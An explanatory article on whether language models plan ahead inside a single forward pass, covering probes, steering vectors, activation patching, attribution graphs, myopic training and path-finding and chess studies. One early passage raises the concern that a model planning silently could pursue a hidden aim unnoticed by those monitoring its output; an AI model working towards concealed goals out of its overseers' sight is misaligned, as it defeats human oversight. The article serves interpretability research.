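# Evidence that language models plan ahead within a forward pass

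## What planning inside a forward pass means and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of the text, a program picks one piece and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write everything this way. Their basic training rewards accurate prediction of the next piece and, on the face of it, nothing further ahead. Yet models write rhyming couplets and working programs, in which an early word often makes sense only because of a later one. Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks to check whether some trace of the later word already exists when the model produces the early word, and whether that trace influences the choice of the early word.

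Planning inside a forward pass is usually called latent planning, though some papers call it implicit planning. The model carries the plan in its internal state and does not write it out, unlike the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, which a person can read. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this difference matters for safety, because a model that plans well without writing anything down could work towards a hidden aim without alerting whoever monitors its output. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about how much evidence is needed to call a model's behaviour "planning".

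### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or special characters such as line breaks. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

During the forward pass, each token is first represented as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, which Ma and Rui (2026) write as $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}$ in *Where's the Plan?*, for layer $\ell$ and position $i$. Each hidden state in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 entries. The model has 64 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 1,280 hidden states, any of which might contain information about a later word. The model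 computes the next token's probabilities directly from only one of them, the hidden state at the last position after the top layer.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (also known as a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which then processes the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). To update the state at position $i$, an attention head scores position $i$ and every earlier position for relevance, then adds a blend of information from them, weighted by those scores. A layer has many heads, which can copy different information from different positions. The attention and feed-forward parts both add their results to the existing vector, so information from a low layer can persist to a much higher one.

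Information can therefore move only upward through the layers and forward through the text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule in its maps of a network, where every input to a component comes from an earlier layer, at the same position or an earlier one.

As a result, later positions can use a plan only in layers above the one where it formed. Suppose that position 12 is a line break, and that at layer 30 the network forms a representation there of a word that will appear eight tokens later. No later token can alter that state, so in practice the software stores what attention needs from it and reuses it in every following pass. Later positions can read it through attention, but only from layer 31 upward, so their layers 1 to 30 run without it. A model with 62 layers, such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, would have 32 left in which to turn the stored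 representation into a preference for one word over another. If position 14 then computes something further from it at layer 45, the positions after it can use that result only from layer 46 upward. Each such step moves the information to a higher layer, until none remain. The information can return to the first layer only through the emitted token, which the next pass takes as input.

A plan might form in the pass that produces the first word of a line and take effect in the pass that produces the fourth. This still counts as planning within a forward pass, because a pass that started from scratch on the prompt and the first three words would compute the same state at the line break and would also contain the attention that uses it. The information must travel through hidden states and not depend on words already written. In the shortest case, the plan forms and takes effect at a single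 position, as when the representation of a coming noun influences the choice between "a" and "an".

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Ameisen, of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, propose a definition with two conditions. Take a prompt of $n$ tokens. The model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that

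- causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$ (forward planning), and
- causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$ (backward planning).

The requirement $k>1$ excludes ordinary next-token prediction, where an internal state of the network naturally represents the next word. "Licenses" means that the words in between create a context in which $t$ fits.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines forward planning as creating representations, at earlier positions, that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. Planning is successful if the early representation plays a causal role in producing the goal and the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen require causation for anything to count as planning,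 whereas Maar and colleagues mostly require it for planning to count as successful. The two standards are still close, because Maar and colleagues want evidence of success before they credit a model with implicit planning.

The clause about likelihood makes "licenses" measurable. Maar and colleagues let a model write the second line of a couplet, then delete that line's last word, hide the first line, and have the model fill the gap. If the hidden line ended in "brick", nothing in the remaining input calls for a rhyme in *-ick*. If the model still supplies one more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the rest of the second line must make that rhyme more likely. However, first lines that end in "night" may share a subject as well as a sound, and the subject alone could make "light" a more likely ending for the next line. Maar and colleagues also run the test on lines for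 which they imposed a different rhyme by intervention, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't fully rule it out.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give a more procedural definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They search for an internal component that points towards a later token, meaning that the token is among the few whose scores the component raises most. Then they suppress the component at its early position. A case counts as planning only if suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output. This excludes some cases that Hanna and Ameisen would admit, such as an article directly before its noun, because there is no token in between. In another respect the test is laxer, because it requires only that the intermediate words change, not that they suited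 the target. A case where the intervention merely disrupted the model would therefore pass too. Nainani and colleagues deal with this by labelling a case "can't say" when suppression produces nonsense. They also use this label when the target word is already in the prompt, since a component that points towards it may merely reflect what the model has read.

The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model selects the target only when it reaches it, based on the earlier text. The two can produce identical output, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a model might continue "For her birthday he" with "knitted her a pair of mittens". If it plans, it has formed a representation of "mittens" by the time it processes "he", and that representation makes "knitted" and then "a pair of" more likely. If it improvises, it produces "knitted" as a plausible thing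 to do for a birthday, "a pair of" as a plausible continuation of "knitted her", and "mittens" only at the end, as something that people knit in pairs.

An intervention could distinguish a planning model from an improvising one. Suppressing the representation of "mittens" at "he" may lead the planning model to write something else, such as "baked her a lemon cake", while the improvising model still writes "knitted her a pair of". Suppressing the same representation just before the last word makes the improvising model end on "socks". Nainani and colleagues define improvisation as the case where the component affects the output only at the position immediately before the target. A model might also combine the two, for example by choosing a rhyme sound early and the word late, or by improvising most of a line and planning its last three words.

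### Readable information and used information

Most early evidence came from predicting later words from hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this can't establish planning, and give two small examples.

A classifier trained on a model's hidden states can predict future tokens even when the model isn't planning. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, the classifier could predict 6, 8 and 10, because each follows from the current number, which the hidden state has to contain anyway. But the model can write 6 by adding two to 4, without representing 10. Similarly, if a model always outputs the same token, the classifier can predict every future token even though the model has nothing to plan.

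The other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may well form as soon as the model has processed "Texas", and it may be responsible for the later word, so that removing it stops the model from producing "Austin". That would satisfy the condition for forward planning. It would not satisfy the condition for backward planning, because "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the city's name. The model would have retrieved the fact early and used it later. Hanna and Ameisen's definition reserves "planning" for cases where the later word affects the words leading up to it. It therefore leaves out cases like this one, although other researchers have taken a particular interest in representations that do nothing for the next token.

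A more general reason to distrust readability is that the prompt may already determine the continuation. If a model always takes the most probable token, the whole continuation follows from the prompt, so any state that preserves the prompt contains enough information, in principle, to work out the continuation. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the related observation that hidden states hold no knowledge absent from the input, so what matters is how the network organises that information and whether it uses it. A classifier that successfully reads the continuation from a hidden state may have computed part of it itself. Sion encountered this problem when trying to read, from a model's hidden states, a path that the model did not choose in a small symbolic world. In one experiment, identifying the chosen candidate was enough to determine the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore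 distinguishes three claims: that a state contains information about a possible future, that the network constructed that information by working through that future, and that the information influenced the choice.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that in real models, a classifier could read information from a position that had little influence on the output. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. A small classifier predicted which of four common animals would appear from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms) between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the lowest. They then replaced the states at that position, in all layers at once, with states from a prompt that had led to a different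 animal. Later tokens that attended to this position received the replaced values. If the information there determined the choice, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested this way, and most of the time the original animal stayed. The rest of the prompt remained intact, however, so the later tokens could have drawn on other positions.

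### Probes, interventions and graphs

The classifier in the animal experiment is a probe: a small model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. Ma and Rui use the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and converts the result to probabilities:

$$f(\mathbf{h})=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

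They fit the probe on 1,000 examples. When such a probe predicts a later word much better than word frequencies alone would allow, information about that word is present at that layer and position in an easily extracted form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ma and Rui raise a serious alternative explanation for rhyme: attention may have copied the sound of the first line's last word to the next position, where no later computation uses it. Flexible probes can also memorise their training labels.

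A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. In Sion's preregistered test on 293 pairs of cases, the probe for unchosen paths had an accuracy of 0.020, far below the 0.195 of a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks representations of unchosen paths, because the result only shows what this particular probe could detect.

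To learn about use, researchers have to change something. One way is a steering vector, a direction that they add to a hidden state to push the output towards a chosen target. Maar and colleagues obtain it by subtraction. They record the hidden states at one position, say the last word of a line, for 85 lines in one rhyme family and 85 in another, and take the difference of the averages:

$$\mathbf{s}_{1\to 2}=m\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1)$$

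Here $m$ sets the strength, and they use 1.5. They add the vector at that single position in a new prompt and let the model continue. If the next line ends in the second family's sound, the state at that position has a causal effect on a word several tokens later, which a probe could not have shown.

Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already represented a plan, since otherwise the intervention would have had no predictable effect. That inference is open to challenge, because at the last word of the first line the vector may do little more than replace that word with another. A model that improvises, looking up that word only when it has to produce the rhyme, would then follow the new sound too. The test therefore depends heavily on where the intervention takes place and whether the words between it and the rhyme adapt. Strength also matters, because a strong enough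 intervention can break the text or produce a word the model would never have planned otherwise.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Ma and Rui run a model on a prompt whose first line ends in "fright" and on a matching one that ends in "fear". They copy the hidden state at one layer and position of the "fear" run into the same place in the "fright" run, replacing the state there. If the continuation now tends to rhyme with "fear", they call the place a causally active planning site. They call what a probe finds only a planning-compatible representation. The inserted state is less artificial than a steering vector because it comes from a real run of the model, but it brings along everything else it contains. Ma and Rui therefore ran controls with a vector of zeros and with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and both left the rate of the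 new rhyme near zero.

The worry about exchanging end-words also applies to patching when the patch is on the end-word itself. Ma and Rui leave open whether a model normally uses the state at a site that responds to patching, or whether the state has an effect only when someone inserts it. If a patch has no effect, the information may have reached the later words by another route.

Probes, steering and patching all require a guess about what to look for. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, contrast them with methods that generate guesses. These start from features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. Individual neurons seldom do, since most respond to several unrelated things. To find features, researchers can train a transcoder, an auxiliary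 network that imitates a feed-forward layer. It takes in the layer's input $\mathbf{h}$ and predicts the layer's output $\mathbf{h}'$ by way of a much wider vector $\mathbf{z}$, in which training pushes nearly all entries to zero:

$$\mathbf{z}=f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}'=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activity of one feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for the Qwen3 models have 163,840 features apiece. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and by checking which tokens it makes more likely. (Nainani and colleagues work with sparse autoencoders, which are similar but reconstruct their own input.)

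A feature for a word that is active well before the word appears is a promising sign of planning, and a transcoder can find it without anyone specifying the word in advance. But this evidence still comes only from observing the model's activations, and the feature's label depends on human judgement. The planning features in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments appear simply to represent a word, both in planning contexts and elsewhere, so only their effects can show that they are part of a plan.

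An attribution graph estimates those effects for a single prompt. Researchers substitute transcoder features for the feed-forward layers, add correction terms (error nodes) that make up the difference from the original model, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature then becomes a plain sum of contributions. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the activity of the source times the weight of the link:

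$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A positive value means that $s$ raised $t$. Researchers can work back from an output word to see whether features for that word at an earlier position contributed to it, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit.

The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may do so by a different mechanism. Because attention stays fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one line to the next but not why. Lindsey and colleagues add in their joint review that error nodes are sometimes so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits. In the study of Claude, the researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treated each graph as a hypothesis to test by suppressing or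 swapping features in the original model. A graph without planning features is harder to interpret, because the model may not have planned on that prompt or the transcoder may have missed the planning features.

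## Whether next-token training rewards preparation: theory and small models

Researchers use probes, patches and attribution graphs to study trained models. They have also studied whether training rewards a network for preparing for later words. The objective scores only the next token, but in a transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, training on a prediction error late in a passage also changes how the network processes the earlier words.

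### How a later error changes an earlier state

During training, a model reads a passage of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss at position $i$, written $\ell_i$, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Training computes the gradient of the total loss, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Because a later position $j$ attends to earlier hidden states, $\ell_j$ depends partly on what the network computed at position $i$. The gradient of $\ell_j$ therefore flows back through attention to the hidden state at $i$ and adjusts the weights that produced it.

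Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating each position as if it had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The gradient is then a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward predicting the next token accurately. The terms with $j>i$, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, reward a state at position $i$ that helps predict later tokens. For example, in "For her birthday he knitted her a pair of mittens", the loss on "mittens" can improve the state at "birthday".

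The off-diagonal terms don't reward everything that planning involves, though. The corpus fixes every word, so a model that puts most of its probability on "baked" after "he" still receives "knitted" as the next input, and nothing in the gradient rewards it for steering the text towards a good ending. It has to learn to choose words that suit a later target by imitating human authors. An author writes "an" because "elephant" comes next, and a model that has already inferred "elephant" will predict "an" more accurately, which lowers the loss at the current position. A model could therefore learn some backward planning even if training had no off-diagonal terms, and this limits what anyone can conclude from removing them.

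### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues propose two hypotheses to explain why hidden states contain information about later tokens, as earlier probing studies had reported. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that don't help predict the next token but do help predict later ones. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token happen to be the ones that help later. For instance, representing the subject as plural after "The keys" is useful immediately, because "are" might come next. If the verb arrives five words later, attention can retrieve the same information, so the model has done no extra computation to prepare for it.

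Their test, myopic training, removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but later losses can't change how the network computes those states. Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here the network uses $\tilde\theta$ at all earlier positions, and only the copy $\theta$ at the current position may vary. The condition says that, given the past as it stands, no other weights would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach, minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach:

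$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta)\;\ge 0$$

A gap near zero supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic solution if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and depends more on the present pass than on past ones. The loss of a real network is not convex, so in practice researchers estimate the gap from two training runs.

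A small gap means that a model could do about as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still pre-cache a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore measure a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model and let a second network, which can use all its computation to predict the next token, read the frozen model's past hidden states. The bonus is how much better the second network predicts than the frozen model.

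They began with an artificial task that a small network can hardly solve without preparation. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin $z_n$, which comes up 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to repeat $x_n$ when the coin shows 0, but it must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the coin shows 1. A two-layer transformer can compute this sum efficiently by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in its first layer, even though $y_n$ never depends on it. Attention in the second layer then collects ten of these sines and adds them. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to compute a complicated function of ten raw numbers in a single step.

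Ordinary training found the efficient solution. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer, but found the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relation to $x$. The network computes the sines even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of them ($0.99^{10}\approx0.90$) go unused at later positions.

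So next-token training can reward preparation. But the network in this task only stores information it might use to compute a later answer. It doesn't represent the answer itself or select anything to lead up to it. Pre-caching is a broader category than planning, so evidence of pre-caching is only weak evidence of planning.

In natural language the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A model with access to only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model achieved about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement over that baseline. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one on the first few tokens of a sequence, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse after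 that. The local myopia bonus was 0.02, which suggests that the ordinary model's predictions of the next token were only slightly less accurate because of computation that helped predict later ones.

The gap grew with size in Pythia, a family of open research models that Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models and that pre-caching becomes non-negligible in larger ones. This result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because both the ordinary and the myopic runs started from models that had already finished ordinary training. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data. The myopic runs may have kept some pre-caching from the earlier training, or may not have had time to adapt to losing it, so it's hard to say whether the measured gap is too small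 or too large. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long. Still, the increase with size fits Hanna and Ameisen's later finding that planning grows with scale in the Qwen3 models.

### What later work changed

The two hypotheses don't cover every case. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for a feature at a given position and layer into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The direct part comes from the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from later tokens that attend to this position. The shared part exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 40, training will adjust the weights to compute it there, and those weights will then tend to compute it at position 12 too, where it may have no use. Myopic training doesn't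 prevent this. A probe might therefore find information about future tokens that doesn't help predict the next token and wasn't computed for later use.

Rofin and colleagues show this in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. In a given position, many squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet the network still represents them, though less accurately than the squares that do. For these squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero. The other two signals were positive, and the shared one was apparently larger.

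They also found that myopic training removes more than foresight. In one toy task, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the letter A. A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer marks each token that comes right after an A, so that its second layer can find those tokens. The marks don't help predict the random half, so only later losses can reward them, and the myopic models never learned the task. Language models also use circuits of this kind, in which one attention step produces information that another uses, to continue a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. Part of any myopia gap is probably due to losing such circuits, which has little to do with planning a word.

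On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones, a far wider gap than GPT-2's. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. A gap of 0.76 in tiny models fits badly with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly at scale. The gap may be so wide partly because the two teams cut the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues cut it at the past hidden state, so a later loss still trains the weights that turn this state into something attention can use. Rofin and colleagues cut it after those weights have acted, so their myopic models are trained less to read the past, including any breadcrumbs.

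Retraining a large model in this way would be very expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later step. With $d_{i+1}$ for the change to the next token and $d_j$ for changes further on, they define

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

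A high $Q$ suggests that the feature mostly helps predict later tokens rather than the next one. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, and checked which features the map relied on. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, the map should have relied more on features with high $Q$, but the correlation was negative. They call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

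That seems right for ordinary text, but it wouldn't rule out planning in particular cases. The map was trained on a broad sample of documents, in which few words need any planning. If planning features are just the usual features for words, as Hanna and Ameisen observed, then most of the time they are active because the word is about to appear. A feature that only occasionally carries a plan would therefore have a low $Q$ when averaged over all those cases.

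Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, addressed the same tension by changing the architecture. If predicting the next token and storing information for later compete for the same hidden state, giving each job its own state should help. They inserted a dummy token after every real one. The network makes its prediction at the dummy token, and positions more than 64 tokens later can attend only to the states of the real tokens. Across five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068, with the largest gain in the largest model. Some of the gain comes from the additional computation, since a control model with the same extra step but no separation also improved. The separated model's loss was about 0.02 lower than the control's at every size.

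Preparing for later tokens therefore makes prediction of the current token modestly worse. But "state" in this experiment covers everything that a later position might use, such as who the characters are or which bracket is still open. The competition shows that models store information for later, but not whether any of that information is a target word.

### The argument that training hides the need to plan

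*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes the main theoretical argument in the other direction. It warns that a model may never learn good next-token predictions because of teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training, whatever it would have written itself. This differs from the common criticism that small errors accumulate during generation. At an error rate of 1% per token, for example, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. The paper treats this as a problem of execution, which checking and backtracking could fix if the model had learned good next-token predictions.

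They test this with a path-finding task. Several arms extend from a central start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with start node 4 and three arms: 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6. The prompt lists the nine edges in random order ("9 1", "10 6", "8 2" and so on) and then names the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7. The start is already known, which leaves three tokens to learn:

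| Token to predict | Answer so far, taken from the data | Edges that fit | Is the goal needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 8, 4 5, 4 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 8 | 8 2 | No |
| 7 | 4 8 2 | 2 7 | No |

For the last two tokens, the model only has to find the edge that begins with the node it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The cheat is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the only remaining training signal comes from the 8. Predicting the 8 requires looking ahead, and the simplest method is to work backwards from the goal, from 7 to 2 to 8, until the path reaches the start.

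Learning that method from a single token is very hard because one wrong backward step takes the network to an unrelated node, where its answer is no better than a guess. A method that is almost right therefore does no better than one that is entirely wrong. With $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, the learner may have to search through $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ combinations, or 1,000 for ten candidates and three steps. If the model also had to derive the 2 and the 7 without help, each would provide partial guidance. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. When its attention is almost all-or-nothing, one term of the loss can stay large while producing an exponentially small gradient, which puts little pressure on the model to correct the error.

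Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments matched their predictions. They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba (which has no attention) on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with $d$ arms, accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as guessing the first step at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal. In the example above, a model given 9 would continue with 1 and 3.

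Removing the cheat helped. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse, so that each step had only one possible continuation. In a "teacherless" version, the researchers replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, so the model had to produce the whole path from the graph alone. This was too hard in most settings, but on some easier graphs the models learned to find the right first step. They learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests they had found the backward method.

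Frydenlund reproduced the failure and showed that teacher forcing is only part of the cause. A model trained only on the first step, where the cheat is impossible, still failed in every trial. When he kept the edges of each arm together and in order, all trials succeeded with two arms, 36% with three, and 9% with four or five. When he also put the question before the graph, all trials succeeded for every number of arms he tried, still with ordinary teacher forcing. Shuffling the edges destroys structure that the model needs, and putting the question last makes the model process the graph before it reaches the question.

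The argument may also apply less well to ordinary text. The task gives its nodes random names, so a partial plan doesn't help, and each supplied token completely determines the next. In ordinary text, after "knitted her a pair of", the last word could still be socks, gloves or mittens. The loss on that word therefore still rewards using information from earlier in the sentence, and even a vague idea of the ending helps. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing would still produce dull stories, in which a model introduces conflicts at random and then forces a resolution, but they admit that this is hard to test. Their result shows that next-token training can fail to produce look-ahead even when the solution is simple, but it doesn't show that this happens with ordinary text.

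### How far ahead information persists

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured whether models trained on next tokens look further ahead when the task demands it. They avoided probes, since a probe may do some of the work itself. They compressed all the hidden states for a prompt, except those of the top layer, into one of a limited number of codes. Another compressor did the same for the top-layer state from which the model produces each later token. The mutual information between the two codes is

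$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together. It is zero if the prompt's code reveals nothing about the later state, and it grows as one code becomes a better guide to the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so the results show how information changes with distance but are not comparable between tasks.

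The models had the architecture of GPT-3 Small. Some were trained to predict only the next token, while others used multi-token prediction, which adds separate outputs for several upcoming tokens during training. In one task, the models continued strings from an artificial grammar, in which mostly local rules determine what may follow. On this task, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value ten positions after the first generated token. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly.

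In the path-finding task, the model had to connect a fixed start to a fixed goal through two intermediate nodes (the short version) or four (the long version). Here the information did not fade steadily with distance. In the short version, the prompt's states were more informative about the second intermediate node, which is next to the goal, than about the first. This is what one would expect from a model that works backwards, and models trained only on the next token showed it too.

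Every graph also contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For prompts that the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's states revealed about the correct path it didn't take and about the decoy:

| Training | Short: unused path ÷ decoy | Short: accuracy | Long: unused path ÷ decoy | Long: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
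| Multi-token | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

The prompt lists the edges of all three paths, so the ratio should be around 1 if the network merely stored the graph. Higher ratios suggest that the network had already separated the routes that reach the goal from the one that doesn't. This is better evidence of computation about the future than the information curves alone, because those could partly reflect the graph's presence in the prompt.

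The next-token model's accuracy of 0.60 on long paths may not show that it looks ahead. In the example Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print, a decoy edge leads from the start node to a node on neither correct path. If the decoy always begins at the start node, a model that picks one of three first steps at random and then follows the edges will be right about two times in three. The next-token model would then be doing no better than the Clever Hans cheat, and only the multi-token model would clearly be looking ahead on long paths, which would agree with Bachmann and Nagarajan. On short paths, however, next-token training was enough, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two objectives across all their tasks.

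The researchers used mutual information to find which parts of the prompt's computation were most informative about the next few tokens of ordinary web text. The top layers and the 16 most recent positions were the most informative, and earlier positions contributed less. The researchers acknowledge that mutual information does not directly measure planning. It describes averages over many prompts and can't show whether the model used the information.

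### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

The clearest case of a transformer using a representation of its own future comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They switched off the engine's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass, and selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They then patched in hidden states from slightly altered boards, one square at a time. In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move of the best line would land (counting each player's turn as one move) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination,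 reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, although the behaviour varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on puzzles that it calls "forgotten" and concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead.

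These results show that a transformer of 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, can learn to look ahead within one pass, but they don't show that a language model does. Leela's network treats the 64 squares as its positions, and each can attend to all the others. The square of a future move therefore has its own hidden state from the start, and information can flow directly from it to the square of the present move. In a language model, the position of a future word doesn't exist yet, so any representation of that word has to sit at an earlier position and compete for space with the prediction made there. The chess network also makes only one choice per pass and starts afresh on the next board, so it never has to carry a plan forward through its own output.

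The training also differs. The network in an engine like Leela learns to match moves that a search has already examined, so its training targets reflect look-ahead. Researchers have also looked for planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. That training rewards the outcome of a whole series of moves, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Next-token training on a fixed corpus has no such reward, so a language model can learn to plan from it only to the extent that planning helps predict what people wrote.

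## Probes that read upcoming words from hidden states

The most direct way to test whether a language model has information about a word it hasn't written yet is to train a probe on the hidden states at earlier positions. Researchers have trained such probes to predict the next few tokens, the topic of the next paragraph, and properties of a whole answer.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the state at position $i$ contains information about the token $k$ steps ahead. They run the model over many texts and store the hidden state at one layer for each position, together with the token $x_{i+k}$ that came $k$ places later. At $k=1$ this is the ordinary next token, so the interesting cases start at $k=2$. A linear probe turns the state into a probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

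$$p_k(v\mid\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i})=\mathrm{softmax}(W_k\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}+\mathbf{b}_k)_v$$

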